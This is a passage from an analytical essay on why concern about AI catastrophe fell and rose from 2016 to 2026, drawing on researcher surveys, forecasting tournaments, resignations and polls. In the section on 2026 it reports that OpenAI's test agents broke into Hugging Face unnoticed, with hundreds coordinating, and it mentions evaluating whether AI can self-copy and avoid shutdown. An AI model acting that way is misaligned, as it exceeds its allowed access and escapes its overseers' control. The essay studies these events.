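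For this to be an information cascade, though, each government would have to treat earlier retreats as evidence that the risk was smaller than it had thought. There is little sign that any did, and they would have had little reason to. Suppose, for illustration, that a government would abandon its safety policies 80% of the time for political or economic reasons, whatever the evidence, and would otherwise follow its private evidence, which is right 70% of the time. It would then retreat 94% of the time if the risk is small and 86% of the time if the risk is serious. Seeing one retreat should therefore raise an observer's odds that the risk is small by only about 9%, whereas private evidence that the risk is small would multiply them by 2.3. A government with contrary private evidence would have to see about ten others retreat before it was rational to ignore that evidence. A single government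 that kept its safety policies would almost cancel the evidence from those ten retreats, because in this example a government keeps them only when its private evidence indicates serious risk.

Governments more likely moved together because they feared penalties. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders who wanted to calm relations with Washington became more hesitant to press for AI policies that Trump disliked. The administration had threatened tariffs in response to foreign rules that it thought discriminated against American technology companies. A minister in that position might privately remain as worried as before, which would be preference falsification. Competition could also have produced the same pattern without penalties or copying, since each country that loosens its rules puts countries with strict rules at a greater disadvantage.

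How the retreat could end depends on why governments joined it. If they were following one another's lead in an information cascade, a small piece of worrying news might be enough to make them reconsider, however many had joined. If they were competing, each would hesitate to tighten its rules alone, even if all were alarmed, and an agreement among the main rivals would matter more than news. If fear of Washington kept others quiet, a change of position there could quickly lead them to speak up. Britain would be among the easiest to move, because it had its own testing institute and a technology secretary who had already called loss of control catastrophic.

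Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted in his RUSI commentary that a major security incident involving a powerful future model might make governments pay attention again. Governments did return to the subject in 2026, after serious incidents, but that is not enough to show that they had been copying one another. Such incidents are a far stronger signal than the mildly contrary study that can break a cascade, and they could also overcome competition or diplomatic caution.

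## What AI researchers' own risk estimates did, 2016 to 2026

Governments gave AI catastrophe less attention in 2024 and 2025, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the risk itself. Researchers may have lost interest too, but most of them never made a public statement, so confidential surveys are the best way to find out. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Each time it invited people who had published at leading machine-learning venues. It did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026, so officials who dropped the subject in early 2025 could not have seen them.

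### Two questions about the worst outcome

AI Impacts has asked about the worst outcomes in two ways that are easy to confuse. Since 2016 it has asked respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extremely bad category is wider than AI catastrophe, since it might include a permanent human dictatorship that used AI.

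In 2022 AI Impacts added a direct question about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment ...". This wording almost matches the definition of AI catastrophe, and respondents do not have to assume anything about how capable machines will become.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 survey round. Grace summarised the next round in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* on 4 August 2022, almost four months before the release of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), by the psychologist Kauk, gives the 2023 mean for the direct question. The figures for December 2024 come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

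| Question | Round | People in the round | Response rate | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
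| Extinction or disempowerment | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% (mean 18.3%) |

AI Impacts asks each question of only some participants in a round. About 150 people answered the direct question in 2022, and 1,321 did in 2023. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, while the later ones covered six venues. Grace and colleagues found that adding venues had no notable effect on opinion. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the December 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although 2,778 people had taken part a year earlier.

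The 5% estimate for an extremely bad effect dates from 2016, seven years before the 2023 warnings, so the warnings cannot have caused it. The 2016 respondents were also not especially receptive to dramatic scenarios. Half of them thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve one another, was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. However, the questionnaire included an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI could be dangerous, so their answers were not completely independent of such warnings.

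### Before and after the 2023 warnings

The median answer to the direct question was 5% in both summer 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the one-sentence statement on extinction all came between those dates. If ordinary researchers had been taking their opinions from famous colleagues or the press, their estimates should have risen most in those months.

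The share of worried researchers did not clearly grow between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad effect from AI, while 25% put the chance at zero. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

Researchers did start to expect advanced AI sooner. In 2022 their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. A year later that date had moved to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six. So respondents took the new chatbots as strong evidence that AI was advancing faster, but the typical researcher did not conclude that catastrophe had become more likely. Bengio, who became alarmed because he came to expect advanced AI sooner, was probably not typical.

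Only 150 people answered the direct question in 2022, so the share who gave a probability above any given level is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. A modest rise during 2023 could have gone unnoticed, but a large shift in researchers' views would have been hard to miss.

By December 2024, fourteen months later, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, Trump had won the American election, and France was preparing an AI summit with almost no room for safety. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the direct question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Their forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved another five years earlier, to 2042.

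If researchers' concern had depended on press coverage or official approval, their estimates should have begun to fall by then. But researchers disagreed about what to do. Portfolio reports that 34% would have been most optimistic if AI progress were faster over the next five years, 34% if it were slower and 29% if it stayed the same. The share who wanted progress to be much slower rose from 5% to 9%, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

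### How solid the rise is

Very few people may have caused the median to double. People who give a probability tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median stays on one of these numbers while opinion shifts, and then jumps. In December 2024, 1,489 people answered one of the three versions, and 51% of them gave 10% or more. Because the 51% is rounded, somewhere between 8 and 22 of those people would have had to say 5% instead for the median of the pooled answers to drop below 10%.

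The mean does not jump in this way, and it rose by 2.1 points. The standard deviation of the answers was 23 points in 2023. If it was about the same in 2024, and about 750 people answered the general version (roughly half of that round's respondents, as in 2023), the rise was about twice the standard error. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. But the mean depends heavily on a minority with very high estimates, and in 2023 it was three times the median.

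The wording of the question affected the answers even more than the passage of time did. In 2023, a randomly chosen group of researchers gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Others estimated the chance that AI would cause it in any way, and their median was 5%. The first event is a special case of the second, so it cannot be more likely. Perhaps mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to picture, which is how Kuran and Sunstein would explain it. AI Impacts kept the general question the same in 2024, so a change of wording did not cause the rise. But researchers do not hold their estimates very firmly if adding a detail to the question can double the median.

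Forecasts of dates are just as sensitive to how the question is framed. In December 2024, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but every occupation by 2098, and nobody has convincingly explained the 56-year gap.

About one invitee in ten replied in December 2024, the same proportion as in Field's much smaller survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 round may have leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to criticism of the series by stressing that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered questions about extinction-like outcomes in two different ways, with similar medians. This is a good answer to the claim that one loaded question produced the result, but it does not show whether worried people were more likely to reply.

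The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023. AI Impacts can compare response rates only by characteristics it knows for everyone it invited, which don't include their opinions about AI risk. If 40% of all researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and 12% of that group replied compared with 8% of everyone else, the overall response rate would be about 10%, but half of the replies would come from the worried group. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the last two rounds, so a change in who answered could explain some or all of the increase.

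Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. It is unclear which way this biases the result. These researchers know the most about the newest systems and some have signed warnings, but their employers also sell AI.

The surveys also can't show whether any individual changed her mind, since each round asked a new group of people. The typical estimate could have risen because researchers became more worried or because people who were already more worried entered the field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) is a rare exception. Its 2019 survey of 296 researchers included people who had answered in 2016. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could have been chance. The comparison covered dates, so it is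 little evidence of whether individuals' estimates of the risk are stable.

These problems weaken the claim that researchers became more worried during 2024, but they matter much less for the claim that researchers' concern did not collapse. A large fall could have gone unnoticed only if, in a single year, worried people had become far more likely than everyone else to reply.

### How widely researchers disagree

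In the 2023 round, the middle 90% of answers to the direct question ranged from 0% to 70%. Grace and colleagues report that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

In November 2026 Kauk put the direct question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers'. Models released since 5 March 2026 agreed with one another even more closely than older ones did. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements, because developers train their models on overlapping text, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

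The models' answers resemble what researchers would have given if they had copied a number from one another. They also had an obvious number to copy, because headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. If researchers had simply absorbed that figure, their answers in December should have clustered around 5%, but a slight majority gave 10% or more. Some could have copied Hinton, who had publicly mentioned 10%, but copying a single source can't explain answers as far apart as 0% and 70%.

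The disagreement is weaker evidence against shared mistakes than against copying, because an error that everyone shares doesn't change how widely the answers vary. If every researcher's estimate were eight points too high because they had all read the same papers, the spread would be exactly as wide as if the average were correct. Wide disagreement therefore can't show how many independent judgements the average contains. The surveys also can't show whether researchers who reach their own numbers still follow famous colleagues when they decide what to sign.

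Researchers can give high estimates of extinction risk and still worry more often about problems such as deepfakes. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. In the December 2024 round, 83% said that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

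### What happens when experts argue

Surveys record what people think before anyone has challenged them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tried to find out what people think after being challenged. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people, some of them specialists in particular dangers and others superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The organisers rewarded good forecasts and persuasive arguments.

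In a forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate barely brought the groups closer. The tournament ended before ChatGPT's release, so neither group was reacting to it or to the warnings that followed.

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version, which it published in 2024. It chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they spent many hours reading and discussing each other's arguments. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

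The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity and the worried group saw 40%. Their disagreement about this century therefore seems to be more about how quickly the world can change than about whether powerful AI is dangerous at all.

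People who had only copied others' opinions should be easy to persuade, because they have no reasons of their own. These people had reasons and kept their positions under strong pressure. But the institute had picked them because their views were firm and far apart, and 22 people can't represent a whole field. The results also give no reason to expect that more discussion will settle the matter. If weeks of argument with a good opponent hardly change anyone's estimate, it is unsurprising that five minutes of reading changed so little in Field's experiment.

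In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same experts repeatedly. In time it should show whether individuals' views are stable, which the AI Impacts rounds can't. The institute's report originally presented one result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after the blogger titotal criticised it, as *Introducing LEAP* records. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say that progress had been closest to the rapid scenario. A question of this kind measures what experts expect their colleagues to think, so an expert who expects slow progress would give a high answer if he believed that the others would overrate that progress.

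In the spring of 2026 the institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The answers don't extend the AI Impacts series, because that definition leaves out a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies and includes a disaster that 90% of people survive. Bloomberg concluded that AI would probably not kill everyone but that the odds were worryingly high.

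Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than specialists do, at least on one measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median specialist expected this by 2030. Superforecasters may still be less worried than specialists, since someone can expect AI to improve rapidly at software and still think people will keep control of AI.

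Other recent estimates are based on even looser definitions of the danger. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative thought that, without more safeguards, there was a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cause losses that large without threatening humanity's survival.

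Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems, and 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll is far too small and informal to compare closely with AI Impacts' surveys. Still, although it followed a summer of serious AI incidents, the share who wanted a slowdown was only a little higher than the 34% who had preferred slower progress in December 2024.

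### The GPT-5 disappointment

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 was close to the kind of small contrary signal that can break a cascade. Altman had said that the model felt like "a PhD-level expert" in every subject, and many people expected a large step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do. GPT-5 set records on standard tests, but it had technical faults, and many users found it worse in daily use. OpenAI also abruptly withdrew its older models and then restored them. The release was weak public evidence that progress was slower than the most alarmed people had thought.

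Officials who already disliked AI regulation seized on it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". Talk of an investment bubble spread at the same time. If the confidence of people warning about AI had depended on general excitement about the technology, it should have weakened that autumn.

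Some researchers had seemed more alarmed than ever just after GPT-5's release. On 21 August, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) described the most worried researchers as close to panic. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that "we've run out of time" to build adequate safeguards. Tegmark said in the same article that the world was two years away from "something we could lose control over". They may have said this before GPT-5 came out, so their remarks do not show how they reacted to the disappointment.

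For an MIT Technology Review article, which he introduced in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. They considered talk of an AI bubble a temporary setback and GPT-5 a distraction. They still did not think AGI was safe or impossible, and they still wanted stronger regulation.

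A small fall in a researcher's risk estimate could be a sensible response to weak evidence. Suppose she thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does. Her estimate of catastrophe over that period is 16%. If she lowers the chance of AGI arriving by then to 75% after seeing GPT-5, her estimate of catastrophe falls to 15%. That change is in the right direction, and it gives her no reason to stop campaigning.

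A critic could reply that no evidence would change these people's minds. Russell told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", which is true of his own argument about badly specified goals. It is less true of Bengio, whose alarm began when his timelines shortened. If shorter timelines were a good reason to start worrying, much longer ones would be a good reason to worry less. Toner answered that the recent lengthening was tiny compared with the earlier shortening. Before ChatGPT, most people expected AGI to be many decades away, and by late 2025 the usual range was from a few years to 20. She thought many people should be working on the problem even if AGI took 30 years.

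New public warnings also continued, which would not have happened in a reversal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and Hinton and Bengio signed it.

The autumn of 2025 was a weak test, though. GPT-5 did well on standard tests, so it offered little evidence that progress had stalled, and a cascade usually survives one mildly contrary signal anyway. Lovely's 20 interviews were with the movement's best-known members, who were speaking on the record and whose reputations and careers depended on the subject. Researchers with no public position would be the most likely to change their minds. A confidential survey of them would have been far more informative than the interviews, but AI Impacts has published none from that period.

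### Experts who changed their minds

Individual histories partly fill this gap, although they cover only what famous people have said in public. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI could become all-powerful by 2027 and then wipe out humanity. By November 2025 he was saying that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he expected AGI around 2030. He remained just as worried about what would follow, and he told Lovely that AI policy "seems to be getting worse".

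Hinton's estimates, by contrast, rose. He had spoken of a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. In December 2024, the month of the AI Impacts survey, he told BBC radio that the chance was 10% to 20% over the next three decades. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance within one decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. That is higher than his 2024 estimate, which amounts to between about 3% and 7% per decade if the yearly risk is constant. Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

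He had meanwhile become more hopeful about one remedy. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people would never keep superior machines submissive, and that developers should instead try to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. This softened his message, since it offered a way for people and superintelligent AI to live together. He did not withdraw his estimate of the danger, and he admitted he did not know how to build such a system.

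Bengio's public views softened more. In January 2026 he told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year, because he thought his research at LawZero, the non-profit he had founded in 2025, pointed to a technical solution. Among the leading voices warning about AI, he is the clearest case of someone becoming more optimistic, and other scientists can examine his reason. But his hope depended on companies adopting the solution, which they had not yet done. In March he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to "evade human control" were on the horizon.

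Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, has mainly changed his view of the timing. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Between them, these four people had become more hopeful about solutions and more worried about the next decade, and their timelines had moved in both directions. They also gave largely unrelated reasons for changing their minds, which suggests that they were not all following one leader.

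## The return of concern in 2026

For most of the two years before the summer of 2026, people who predicted an AI catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr reported in Greek. This fits the retreat from safety around the Paris summit. Most attention went to how AI might help or harm the economy. Then the fear of catastrophe returned to public debate in about ten weeks, between a security incident in July and an agreement at the White House at the end of September.

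### From the July incident to the White House accord

In late July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI and METR, an independent research group, later reported that OpenAI's testing procedures had gaps and that hundreds of agents had coordinated.

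More than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter that month called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Lichtenberg, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and they asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

In early September OpenAI released a new model, Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might begin the era of AGI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent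 systems.

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, who had attacked "so-called 'safety' standards" in 2025, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and for independent evaluators to examine the companies' models.

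Congress did not pass an AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described how the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on one. A day later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

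President Trump had dismissed the warnings as a "hoax", but at the end of September he signed an accord on AI safety with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, and Trump spoke of "self-policing". The accord is an example of AI safety becoming more prominent in policy without any sign that the president's own view of the danger had changed.

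### New evidence and repeated warnings

The July incident gave people evidence they could not have had in 2023. Until then, the claim that AI agents might act outside the limits their developers set rested mostly on arguments and laboratory tests. Now OpenAI had admitted, against its own interest, that this had happened to a real target, and an outside group had looked into it. That is strong public evidence that developers can lose track of what their agents are doing. It is much weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control of such systems, since OpenAI's staff were still able to investigate, publish a report and change their procedures.

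The capability results were also new. On the day of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI said that its AI agents had solved Navier–Stokes, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and on 6 October it released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that many of the results are correct but argues that finding proofs is different from inventing new theories, and that no system has shown it can keep improving itself without people directing the work. If he is right, the autumn's results are good evidence of how able AI has become but not much evidence about whether it will run out of control.

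The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey gives a rough guide to how far such results should move someone's estimate. According to Insider.gr, its forecasters' probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity about doubled when they assumed rapid progress. The median AI specialist had put that chance at 2% by 2050, so a specialist who became convinced in the autumn that progress would be rapid might reasonably move to about 4%. That is still far below Hubinger's estimate, although his covers a worse outcome and a shorter period.

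Coxon's warning mostly repeated earlier ones. Lichtenberg counts it as at least the fifth notable resignation or collective statement over safety from the leading laboratories since 2023. His colleagues' statements were more informative. Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". Hubinger said the company had no plan for controlling superintelligent systems, which gave outsiders evidence that only employees had.

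The judgements of Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Hinton are far from independent, though. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work on safety at the same company and have presumably seen the same internal evidence, and Field's survey found that people who choose that work tend to be unusually worried. When Hinton gave the BBC a figure of 10% for the next decade that month, he may have been commenting on a number already in circulation.

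TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* recounts a Guardian report from late autumn that AI companies knew of a development that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments, perhaps within months. The US National Security Agency then said that privately disclosed advances in AI posed "a significant threat" to information security, and several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged organisations to change their encryption. The agency and the companies may have relied on the same unpublished result. The public can't examine that result, so people have to judge the claim by who is making it, as they did with the signatures of 2023.

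### Why Coxon reached a larger audience than Leike

In May 2024 Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, resigned, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Lichtenberg called Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and compared their audiences.

| Resignation | Date | Views of the post on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
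| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Klainerman puts Coxon's total above 170 million views. One person can account for many views, so Lichtenberg overstates the case when he later writes of 100 million accounts. Still, no plausible correction would close a gap of sixteen times or more.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is anger about data centres, the vast computing sites that AI companies are building. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not a political subject. Several opinion trackers found that the public went from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried that data centres would raise electricity bills. By then the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, had moved to pause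 or restrict building. On this view, Coxon spoke to people who already disliked the companies he was accusing.

Lichtenberg thinks an availability cascade and an information cascade may also have helped. He adds that chance can start a cascade, for instance through which accounts happen to share a post first. He cautions that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make his claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

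The timing supports only part of this. Sharma resigned just as opinion on data centres was turning, and his post reached a sixth as many people as Leike's. By late July the anger was well established and the Hugging Face incident was public, yet the employees' letter, with more than 1,100 names on it, drew a much weaker political response than Coxon's post. So neither the anger nor the incident was enough by itself. Unlike the letter, Coxon's post came from one identifiable person who had given up a well-paid job and could tell his story on television. Kuran and Sunstein would expect a vivid story like that to spread further than a list of signatures. Luck could account for the rest, but there is no way to test that.

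Lichtenberg gives little weight to a simpler possibility, that the evidence had changed. In 2024, readers deciding whether to believe Leike had no incident to connect with his complaint. In September 2026 they had the Hugging Face break-in, the similar disclosures and METR's findings, all from the previous two months, so it was reasonable for them to pay more attention to the same warning.

The information cascade fits the politicians better than it fits ordinary readers. A reader who opened Coxon's post could see his reasons, while a senator who responded within two days had little time to study the technical reports and was probably reacting to the crowd. But a senator who follows the crowd may only be judging what voters care about, as Baeza-Yates was judging publicity when he signed the pause letter. Such copying would end when voters lost interest, regardless of the evidence.

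The link with data centres also makes concern about AI catastrophe look broader than it is. Someone who is angry about her electricity bill will stay angry even if researchers prove that advanced AI is easy to control, because her anger isn't about catastrophe.

### What the public thinks

American opinion on AI catastrophe has divided along political lines since 2023. That year, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were worried that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, despite three years of warnings that included the most widely seen resignation post. If repeated warnings alone made people worried, concern should have risen in both groups, since both lived through the same news.

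One advantage of the comparison is that the same pollster asked at both dates. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and nobody in the middle changed, concern rose by only four or five points overall. A weakness is that YouGov samples people who volunteer to join its online panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes all such polls because the method can give badly biased results. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while the Pew Research Center found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel. Any bias that stayed the same from 2023 to 2026 would distort the estimated change in concern less than the estimated level.

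Other pollsters asked different questions about the danger in September and October. Common Dreams reported a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI companies' precautions. Quinnipiac University asked about human survival in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covered the latest of the American polls, conducted for ABC News and the Washington Post.

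| Source | Date in 2026 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Dreams (Politico) | Published 16 September | How great is the risk that AI could destroy humanity one day? | 63% from "moderate" to "certain" |
| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos) | Ended 20 September | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% not far enough |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
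| The Pulse of NH (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 9–13 October | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |

The three figures on humanity's survival, 63%, 73% and 33% in date order, could all have come from a public that never changed its mind, though they look like a surge followed by a collapse in about two weeks. If a third of people think the risk is high and another 30% think it moderate, Politico would find 63% and the October poll 33% on the same day. Quinnipiac asked about concern, and someone can be very concerned about a danger she thinks unlikely, as Koppel was in 2023 about a 1% chance. Roser takes Quinnipiac's 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is fair only if "risk" covers any danger that "could potentially" exist.

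The Reuters/Ipsos question does not mention extinction, and people could answer it with job losses or hacking in mind. In Britain, YouGov's *possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026) asked whether this was realistic or unrealistic, which measures whether people can imagine it more than how likely they think it is.

The answers a pollster offers matter as much as the question. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% of people said AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% said positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. Three weeks later, in the ABC poll, which Ipsos also conducted, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving almost nobody undecided. Pew offered a middle answer, and 37% chose it. The options also affected answers about a pause. Politico found that 48% supported pausing the development of more advanced models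 and 31% supported continuing. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, 47% chose that and only 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

Only repeated questions can show a trend, and answers to the few that pollsters repeated in 2026 changed very little. In March 55% of people told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did, although the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's post fell between the two polls. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. With about 1,300 people in each sample, chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten.

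The bigger change in opinion came earlier. In 2021 about twice as many people told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI as said the reverse. By June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, although Pew had slightly changed its introduction to the question. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's yearly survey of fears for the first time this year. The researchers collected the answers in the spring, before the summer's incidents. Respondents' main fears about AI were that it would harm politics and the economy. The events from July to September therefore seem to have changed how much people talked about AI far more than what they thought of it.

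Americans also worry more about other dangers from AI than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% of many lost jobs and 54% of greater inequality, compared with 33% for extinction. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order, and that most people want the United States to develop AI faster than China does.

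It is harder to say whether the concern lasted beyond September. In ABC's October poll, a third of Americans still saw a high risk of extinction, and two thirds, including 54% of Republicans, said the federal government did too little to regulate AI. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts that view at 64%, but AP and its partner NORC did the interviews in September. In November the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 Russians whether fears of losing control of AI were well founded or exaggerated. In Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), the answers add up to 59% for well founded and 31% for exaggerated. Older Russians worried more than younger ones, whereas in the ABC poll younger Americans were more negative about AI. None of these polls shows a fall, but none measures the same thing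 as a September poll, so a modest fall could easily have gone unseen.

### What the midterms changed

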